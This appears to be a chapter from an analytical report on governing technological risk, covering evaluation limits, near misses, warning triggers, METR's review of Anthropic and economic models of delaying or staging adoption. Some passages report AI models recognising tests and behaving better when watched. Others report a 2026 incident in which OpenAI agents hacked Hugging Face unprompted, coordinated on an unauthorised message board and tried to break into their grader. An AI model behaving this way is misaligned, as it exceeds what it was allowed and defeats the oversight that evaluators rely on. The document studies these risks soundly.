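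The main weakness of these tests is that a good result can mean either that the model is safe or that the test missed something. Medicine has a longer record on this. Olson and colleagues (2000) examined 150 drugs known to be toxic to people and found that animal tests had given some warning of 71 percent of the toxic effects and missed the rest. Because the study included only harmful drugs, it does not show how often animal tests raise false alarms.

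AI tests can also become too easy. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, even a much more capable successor can score only a little higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing harder tests, which take longer and cost more to check.

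Tests can also mislead if a product behaves differently while being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

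AI models can already tell tests from real use to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Models have become far more capable since then.

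A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by suppressing patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests, and saw a moderate increase in bad behaviour in some cases. So part of the model's good behaviour probably depended on recognising that it was being tested. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, monitor models in ordinary use, or examine a model's internal workings as Anthropic did, but none of these methods is fully reliable yet.

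### Clean records and near misses

People often take a long period without an accident as proof of safety. For rare disasters it proves very little. If the chance of disaster is p each year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest yearly chance that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

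Fifty years without a catastrophe cannot rule out a yearly chance of nearly 6 percent. The highest chance that a clean record cannot rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of years or trials. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 a year would therefore take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. If an AI model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials, its failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily uses. The rate could be higher still if the trials do not resemble real use or if the product changes.

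The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident before Challenger broke up in January 1986. That record was compatible with a chance of disaster of almost 12 percent per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported that managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

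Engineers had some warning before a rubber ring sealing one of Challenger's booster rockets failed, because hot gas had damaged these rings on earlier flights. Managers had taken the safe landings of those flights as a sign that the rings had enough safety margin. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found a similar mistake in experiments. People who learned of a near miss were more willing to take the same risk than people who knew nothing about it.

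Near misses are useful because they are more frequent than disasters, but counting them is not enough. Suppose an industry has had ten near misses in 50 years, or 0.2 a year, and no disasters. At 95 percent confidence, the chance that a near miss turns into a disaster could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent, so the yearly chance of disaster could still be about 5 percent. The 50 years without a disaster already give an upper limit of about 6 percent, so counting near misses hardly improves the estimate.

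The estimate improves if investigators work out what prevented each disaster. Suppose every near miss got past all but one safeguard, and separate tests show that the last one fails one time in ten. The best estimate is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent a year, which is a serious danger. At that rate, an industry would still have a 36 percent chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster.

Collecting this information takes money and the trust of the people who report it. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which has received about two million reports. People who report their own unintentional mistakes get some protection from penalties. NASA runs the system because pilots might be reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. The reports are useful for finding hazards but not for calculating reliable accident rates, because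 reporting is voluntary and an unknown number of incidents go unreported.

In a widely publicised near miss for frontier AI in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI published its findings in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board.

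Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work, so they had evidently worked out that they were being evaluated. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

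That timetable is a guess by the head of a rival company who wants the whole industry to slow down. But Amodei says similar, milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI. The damage may have stayed small because the agents had limited ability rather than because a safeguard worked. If so, that protection weakens as models become more capable.

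### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

Warnings only help if somebody acts on them. The European Environment Agency examined failures to act in two collections of case studies, both called *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. They cover more than 30 hazards, including leaded petrol, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In many of the cases, somebody raised a reasonable alarm decades before governments took effective action.

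A British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 report from the European Environment Agency, cites an estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993. In 1965, the link to cancer was plausible but unproven. The agency recommended monitoring long-term effects, actively looking for gaps in knowledge, and being willing to act before the evidence is conclusive.

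These reviews chose hazards already known to be real, and many other early warnings may have been wrong. The 2013 volume therefore examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. It found only four clear false alarms, including the American response to swine flu in 1976 and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still unsure, or governments had never regulated the product or activity.

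Early warnings may still be right far less than 95 percent of the time. If 10 technologies in 1,000 are dangerous, and a screening method catches nine of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 safe ones, only nine of its 108 alarms will be right. Governments in the agency's cases probably raised few false alarms because they waited for strong evidence, which would also explain why they acted so late. A method that catches rare catastrophes early will probably raise many more false alarms, so the first response to an alarm should usually be modest, such as more tests or a short delay.

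In 1976, swine flu prompted an expensive response in the US. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population, fearing a pandemic that never came. It stopped that December, after vaccinating about 45 million people, because some were developing a rare form of paralysis.

Neustadt and May (1986), in *Thinking in Time*, recount that Russell Alexander, a member of the government's advisory committee, asked in March what evidence would make the committee switch from vaccinating people to storing the vaccine. Nobody settled on an answer. If the committee had agreed to store the vaccine unless the virus spread beyond the base, it could have prepared for a pandemic at much lower risk.

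Deciding beforehand which results will trigger action takes little effort, and makes it harder for people with money at stake to explain away a bad result. It works best if the trigger specifies what will be measured, who will measure it, what level requires action and what that action will be. It fails if the trigger is vague, if the company can rewrite it, or if nobody outside the company can see the measurement. All three problems are relevant to AI, and the last is especially hard to solve when the most important evidence is commercially valuable.

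### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine whether AI development at Anthropic was accelerating and whether AI was the cause. The worry is that if AI speeds up building better AI, progress could compound and leave less time to find dangers in each new model. METR published its results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

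METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Brinsa notes that they neither requested nor received access to those unreleased models. METR therefore audited Anthropic's records rather than running new tests.

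Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this estimate partly on a combined score from many tests, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

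*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's accelerating progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The acceleration might be smaller than it appears, because it may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than the scores showed.

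Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

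Anthropic also dropped a planned check, before METR had reached a conclusion, of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. The check could have given outsiders one of the figures they most need to judge whether the company's safety work is keeping up. METR was open about these limits and could say where a redaction affected its findings, but it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

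The assessment also tested one of Anthropic's own triggers, an early-warning threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

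In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

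A precise number did not prevent this dispute, because the measurement's uncertainty was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. A trigger also needs a rule for uncertain results. METR's figure is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule to act when the best estimate reaches 2 would mean waiting, while a rule to act as soon as the interval includes 2 would mean acting now. The second rule would produce more false alarms, but it is the better choice for an early warning if the first response takes few resources and a late one could be disastrous.

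## Deciding whether to go ahead, wait or try on a small scale

A warning usually arrives before anyone can be sure the danger is real. A company or government can then launch fully, wait for more evidence, or start with a small trial. The best choice depends largely on whether people could undo the harm and whether they would discover the danger by studying the technology or only by using it.

### The value of being able to decide later

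Suppose a new technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it brings a gain of 10 a year for two years. It has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes a single, irreversible loss of 200. A full launch now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2

If society had to decide today, it should reject the technology. But suppose a year of study would show for certain whether the technology is safe. Society could then wait, and launch in the second year only if the study found it safe. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra worth of being able to decide later with better information.

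Waiting is so valuable here because the harm is irreversible. If a dangerous technology instead did 100 of harm a year only until society withdrew it, an immediate launch would be worth 18 − 10 = 8. Waiting would still be worth 9, but the choice would hardly matter.

A launch can be worthwhile but premature. A technology with a 90% chance of being safe might bring 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, with an expected loss of 20 from the chance that it is not. Launching now would be worth 90 − 20 = 70. If a year's wait would reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting would be worth 81, because it would give up an expected gain of 9 but avoid the expected loss of 20. A second year of waiting would give up another 9 and reveal nothing new, so a delay should end when it stops producing evidence.

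Now suppose that people can discover the danger only by using the technology. After waiting a year, society would know no more than before, and launching for the one remaining year would be worth 9 − 20 = −11. Nobody should launch then, so waiting is worth 0. A first-year trial at one tenth of full scale is better. If the loss shrinks in proportion, the trial itself is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. It also allows a full launch in the second year if the technology proves safe, which is worth 9, so the whole plan is worth 7.9.

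| Choice in the first year | Value if a year of study reveals the danger | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch | −2 | −2 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 |
| Trial at one tenth scale | 7.9 | 7.9 |

A small trial is a bad idea if the possible loss is as large as in a full launch. A faulty medicine injures roughly a tenth as many people if a tenth as many take it, but an engineered virus could do its full damage after escaping from a single laboratory. If the loss stays at 200, the plan is worth 0.9 − 20 + 9 = −10.1, which is worse than an immediate full launch.

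A trial can also miss the danger, in which case the full launch that follows adds a loss of 180. Allowing for this, the plan is worth 7.9 minus 18 times the chance that the trial misses a real danger. It is worth trying only if the trial would catch a real danger more than about 56 percent of the time. Small trials often miss rare harms. A side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 has only a 26 percent chance of appearing even once among 3,000 volunteers.

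### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. Every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

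An industry should switch once

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × lasting loss if stuck

The industries that could do the least damage meet this condition first. The others meet it later, as the chance of disaster falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows.

The paper's numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the industries using the new technology are then stuck with it, and the yearly damage is one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. Putting these figures into the paper's formula gives the following path.

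| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Share of industries that should have switched (2.6 percent growth) | Share that should have switched (3.8 percent growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts slightly earlier but takes almost 60 years to reach every industry, compared with a little over 40 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. A technology that grows faster also becomes capable of more damage. And most of its benefits lie far in the future, so an early delay loses only a small part of their total value.

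The result depends heavily on the assumption that stuck industries stay stuck forever. Because the model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, a permanent yearly loss growing at 2.6 percent counts for about 71 times its first-year value, and one growing at 3.8 percent counts for 500 times. If industries could escape after 20 years, these multiples would be about 17 and 20. The faster technology would then justify faster adoption in this example, because its extra output would outweigh the slightly larger loss.

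### Why one tax for everyone is not enough

Left to themselves, companies switch to a new technology too early because they count only the damage that they would suffer. They may also switch in the wrong order. Suppose a disaster would cost a social media company 1.5 times its output but cost society 5 times that output, through disinformation that harms democracy. For a furniture maker, both costs would be 2 times its output. The furniture maker should switch first, but the social media company will switch sooner because it has less to lose.

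A tax at the same rate on every user of the technology would delay both companies without changing which one goes first. It can produce the right result only if the industries that endanger others most also have the most to lose themselves. A separate tax for each industry could correct the order, but a government would need to know the likely damage in each one.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date, while the rest choose freely. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often refers to a supervised trial. The ban works best alongside a uniform tax, since the ban corrects the order in which industries adopt the technology and the tax slows the others. A government still has to identify the most dangerous uses in advance, but it doesn't need to put an exact figure on each.

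### When use produces the knowledge

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about the danger arrives at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does. They chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that conclusions about when to adopt the technology depend heavily on this assumption.

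In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the market that uses the technology. A technology might bring benefits of 10 a year but, if harmful, also cause damage of 100 a year. If nobody could learn whether it was harmful, launching it would make sense only when the chance of harm was below 10 percent.

If society can withdraw the technology, learning through use favours going ahead. At a 15 percent chance of harm, a full launch loses 5 on average in the first year. But it also shows whether the technology is harmful. There is an 85 percent chance that it is safe and use can continue, gaining 10 in the second year, or 8.5 on average. The average total over both years is −5 + 8.5 = 3.5. In this example, a launch is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 18 percent.

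If society cannot withdraw the technology, the best plan is usually a partial launch. At a 9 percent chance of harm, someone who expected to learn nothing would launch fully, but the chance to learn from use makes it better to start with about 56 percent of the market. At 11 percent, someone who expected to learn nothing would not launch at all, but the chance to learn makes it worth starting with about 45 percent. Learning through use therefore makes optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to launch. These trials cover much more than a tenth of the market because, in this model, a small trial misses most harms.

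Gans calls evidence that people can gather without putting a technology on the market "lab learning". It is never a reason to launch sooner, and it gives optimists a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible. It works best for products that behave much the same in a laboratory as in ordinary life, such as medicines and building materials, and less well for a social media algorithm, whose effects depend on how millions of people respond to it.

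Managing AI's risks requires learning both before and after release. Evaluators can test a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone buys it, but its effects on schools or jobs will mostly appear in use. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that appear in use, along with misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument for speed holds only if people notice the harm while they can still respond. If the first sign of trouble is the catastrophe itself, there may be no later chance to apply what people learn from it.

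### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Some danger may remain even after every useful test has been done. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) works out how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth.

"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" starts with an AI that, each year it runs, raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Judging by what people in the United States will pay to reduce their risk of death, a year of life there is worth about $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption. A 1 percent risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should run the AI. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the cost rises to 12 percent, and society should not run it at all.

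As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to further consumption. In the 1 percent case, society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the AI should run for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but the risk of extinction would be 33 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, the AI should run for four and a half years, which would raise consumption by 57 percent and carry a 4 percent risk of extinction.

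Jones then considers a one-time gamble, taken when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking for each of three possible rewards.

| Wellbeing added by each doubling of consumption | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
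|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, the gains from doubling consumption forever add up to a finite total, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one, so infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does. Economists mostly prefer assumptions like these to the one in the top row, where almost any gamble short of certain extinction is acceptable. By the same reasoning, poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so they may reasonably accept more risk.

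Longer lives change the answer a lot because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. But in Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of one person in ten. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than that, and they would accept less risk. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption, but can raise it above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate, because many future generations would live longer too.

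Jones's calculations leave out safety research. If another year of work could make the AI safer, it may be better to wait even when the present risk is below the limit in the table. Jones suggests applying the calculations once further delay would no longer reduce the danger.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones compares a risky AI with a world that faces no other risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the world is already dangerous, so faster progress can shorten the time people are exposed to risk. They add that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety, because as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their own lives more. The yearly risk may therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

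In one simulation, the risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip ten years of fairly small risk. This gain occurs only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough. If each doubling of consumption adds as much to wellbeing as the last, spending on safety grows too slowly in the model and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

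Step risk, the danger of each new advance, may increase with speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the revised paper on this point. Faster growth adds to step risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the number of experiments under way. The safest speed then has an upper limit, but stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

To see why, suppose a society will make ten advances. Living with its present technology adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard each year, and making v advances in a year adds 0.0025 × v². The ten advances take 10/v years, so the total is

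H = (10/v) × (0.01 + 0.0025v²)

This comes to 0.125 at one advance a year, 0.10 at two and 0.125 again at four. Two advances a year is the safest speed, and a society moving more slowly than that could become richer and safer by speeding up. If its present technology were ten times safer, the safest speed would fall to about one advance every 19 months. The safest speed therefore depends on how dangerous present technology is and how much danger rushing adds.

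Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed also assumes that governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy falls far short of this. They do not oppose regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their imagined society safer.

### What delay costs

Caution can mean giving up a great deal of income. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example with the faster technology, industries that switched would be 72 percent more productive after 30 years than those that had not. But only 14 percent of industries would have switched by then, so the economy would produce over a third less than it could. It would give up this income to avoid a disaster that had only a 5 percent chance of ever happening.

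Delay can also lead to deaths. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, as Jones supposes, it would save about 40 million people a year in a world of 8 billion. A year's delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point to save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. If future generations are counted, a smaller reduction would be enough. Jones's figure is an optimistic assumption, and no single AI model would bring the whole benefit at once. A company that holds back its next model can keep selling its current one, so its customers lose only the improvement.

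Other dangers continue while a technology is delayed. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, gives the example of nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing while nuclear power was delayed, so people burned more coal, even though opponents of nuclear power were not campaigning for coal. Before delaying a technology, it is worth asking what people will use instead.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a different reason to doubt that slowing AI is the main task. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. They call for institutional reform and a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems safe is only one. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected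 of these defences.

If hospitals, courts and companies take years to reorganise around each advance, society has more time to learn than the speed of AI research suggests. This is plausible for harms that depend on wide adoption, but less reassuring about harms that can occur without it, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents.

The argument for resilience holds even when adoption is fast. In the two-year example, suppose better defences would cut the loss from a dangerous technology from 200 to 50. If those defences were already in place, a full launch now would be worth 18 − 5 = 13, compared with 9 for waiting a year to study the technology. An immediate launch is better than waiting whenever the possible loss is below 90.

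Building defences can also justify a delay that would reveal nothing about the danger. If the danger could be discovered only through use, and even a small trial could cause the full loss, waiting for evidence would be worth nothing. But if society spent the year building defences that cut the loss to 50, a full launch in the second year would be worth 9 − 5 = 4.

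## Funding safer and protective technologies first

Governments and philanthropists can pay for protective technologies that companies have little reason to build. They can also help a safer product win customers before a dangerous one becomes hard to replace.

### Types of protective technology

Sandbrink and colleagues describe three types of protective technology. A safety technology modifies a dangerous technology so that it does less harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can use software to check each order for genes from dangerous pathogens. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, reduces the harm without modifying the dangerous technology. A substitute offers similar benefits at lower risk. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines for wild animals. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread from animal to animal in a live virus, but a vaccine that needs no virus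 might do the same job more safely.

The type of technology affects whose cooperation a funder needs. A defence can work even if the makers of the dangerous technology ignore it. A substitute has to attract customers, and a safety technology works only if the people who run the dangerous technology adopt it. For example, in the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, that installation lagged for years, and that the codes may have been all zeros.

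### Choosing what to fund

A funder could work through four steps:

1. Name the risk. "Biotechnology" is too broad to suggest a remedy, but "an engineered virus that spreads before people feel ill" is specific enough.
2. List the technologies that would reduce it. For this virus, they might include screening of DNA orders, better indoor air filters and sewage tests that detect unfamiliar viruses.
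3. Check whether money would speed up each technology, and whether people would be using it in time.
4. Choose support that addresses whatever is holding the technology back. A grant helps if nobody knows how to build it, and a guaranteed order helps if nobody wants to buy it yet.

Sandberg expects funding to help most in neglected fields and where researchers can improve something that already works, and to help less where they need entirely new tools. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

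Timing can make one project much more valuable than another. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in six years and then create a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, which either a vaccine or a detector would cut to 0.2 percent. A grant could bring one of them forward by three years. If the vaccine arrives in year 7 instead of year 10, it removes 0.8 percentage points of risk in each of three years, or 2.4 points in all. If the detector arrives in year 4 instead of year 7, it removes only 0.8 points, because two of the three years gained come before the danger begins.

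A protective technology must also be put into use before it can help, which can take years after its invention. Large quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects data today, and attackers can store encrypted data now to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed adding the number of years data must stay secret to the number of years needed to install new encryption. The total must be less than the number of years until such a computer exists. If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and installation takes eight, the computer must be more than 28 years away.

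It can be hard to decide which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives five examples that well-informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but could tempt it to strike first by reducing its fear of retaliation. A nuclear force that can survive an attack both threatens other countries and deters them. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments influence over their users' minds. Cooling the planet artificially could limit climate change but disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who vaccinates his own side before releasing a disease.

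Nielsen recommends regular, independent re-evaluation of whether a technology is protective. He thinks the answer is clearer for existing technologies, and gives flame-retardant building materials as a clear case. But in 2013 countries agreed to phase out HBCD, a flame retardant used mainly in building insulation, because it is toxic and builds up in living things. A funder can limit the damage from such mistakes by paying in stages and supporting more than one option.

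### Why research follows profits and past research

A short period of support can sometimes change the direction of research for good. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy in which scientists choose between improving clean and dirty technologies. They choose whichever pays better, which depends on the price and market size of what each technology produces. It also depends on past research, because each improvement builds on earlier ones. Roughly,

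reward for clean research ÷ reward for dirty research = relative price × relative market size × relative quality so far

If a dirty technology starts ahead of a clean one, it attracts more research and gets further ahead. This is an example of what economists call "directed technical change", in which incentives influence what people invent.

Suppose, to simplify, that research is more profitable on whichever technology has the higher quality. The dirty technology starts at 100 and the clean one at 50, and only the one researchers work on improves, by 10 percent a year. If a subsidy moves all the researchers to the clean technology, its quality reaches 107 after eight years. The subsidy can then end, because clean research is more profitable. If it ended after five years, the clean technology would be at only 81 and the researchers would go back to the dirty one. If the government waited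 ten years before starting the subsidy, the dirty technology would have reached 259, and the subsidy would have to last 18 years.

Temporary support works only if customers can easily switch from one technology to the other. With the figures Acemoglu and colleagues use in their model, it is enough if a 1 percent rise in the relative price of dirty inputs cuts their use relative to clean inputs by at least 1.5 percent. If buyers switch less readily, support has to be permanent. If the two inputs have to be used together, the only way to avoid disaster in the model is to stop economic growth.

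Solar power can replace much of the electricity from coal, but software that monitors an AI model does not replace the model. A company that does not pay for the harm it causes may stop buying the software when the subsidy ends, even if it has become very good. Temporary funding is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect if it goes to a safer kind of AI that can do the same work as the existing kind. Monitoring may need continuing support, or a rule that requires companies to use it.

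Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both a tax on pollution and support for clean research. In one of their examples, the carbon tax would have to start 40 times higher without the research subsidy. They also find that if clean and polluting inputs are very close substitutes and the discount rate is low, delaying these policies by ten years does as much harm as permanently giving up 8.5 percent of consumption.

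### Evidence from the car industry

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested these ideas using patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors. They counted patents for combustion engines as dirty and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. To leave out trivial inventions, they kept only patents filed in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States, which left 18,652 dirty patents and 6,419 clean ones.

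Fuel taxes change at different times in different countries, and carmakers depend on different markets. Aghion and colleagues used where each company had filed patents before 1986 to estimate the fuel price that mattered to it. They then compared how companies facing different price changes altered their research from 1986 to 2005. The table shows the approximate effect of a 10 percent increase in each factor.

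| 10 percent more of | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +10% | −6% |
| The company's own past clean research | +3% | No clear change |
| The company's own past dirty research | +1% | +6% |
| Other companies' clean research in the same countries | +3% | −1% |
| Other companies' dirty research in the same countries | −2% | +2% |

Past research clearly matters, and most companies had done far more research on dirty technology than on clean technology. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge does not overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent price rise brings the date forward to 2020. The rise is much less effective if the simulation leaves out the effect of past research, so that effect eventually helps clean technology even though it protects dirty technology at first.

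The evidence that fuel prices affect patenting is weaker for clean patents than for dirty ones. In a check on a shorter period, two of three statistical methods showed no significant effect on clean patents. Public research subsidies also had no detectable effect, as a 10 percent increase was associated with a change in clean patents of between −0.5 and +0.4 percent. The subsidies may have been small compared with the companies' own budgets, and patents leave out much of what universities learn. Still, the study gives better support for making a dangerous product more expensive than for subsidising research on its replacement.

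### Driving down the price of solar power

Governments can also help a substitute by buying it while it is still expensive. With solar power's price fall of about 20 percent per doubling of total output,

price after n doublings = starting price × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings of total output cut the price to about 11 percent of what it was, but they amount to a 1,024-fold increase. Each dollar of support lowers the price more when it comes early, because the first doublings require relatively few panels.

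Suppose manufacturers have made 1 million units of a safer product at a cost of $100 each, and a dangerous rival costs $50. If the safer product follows the same cost curve as solar panels, its cost will fall to $50 after slightly more than three doublings of total output, to 8.6 million units. A government could cover the extra cost until then for about $107 million. Two more doublings would reduce the cost to $32 and save buyers about $300 million. A company might not make this investment itself, because competitors could copy what it learned.

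A curve fitted to past prices does not prove that buying more of a product will make it cheaper. Prices can also fall because of research or cheaper materials, and lower prices can themselves increase sales. Sandberg notes that learning curves may partly reflect survivorship bias, since technologies that never became cheap tend to disappear from the record. Nuclear power in the United States became more expensive as the country built more reactors in the 1970s. A government can limit the risk of a similar outcome by making each round of purchases conditional on a fall in cost.

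### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once a safer substitute themselves. Early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners, and to clean microchips.

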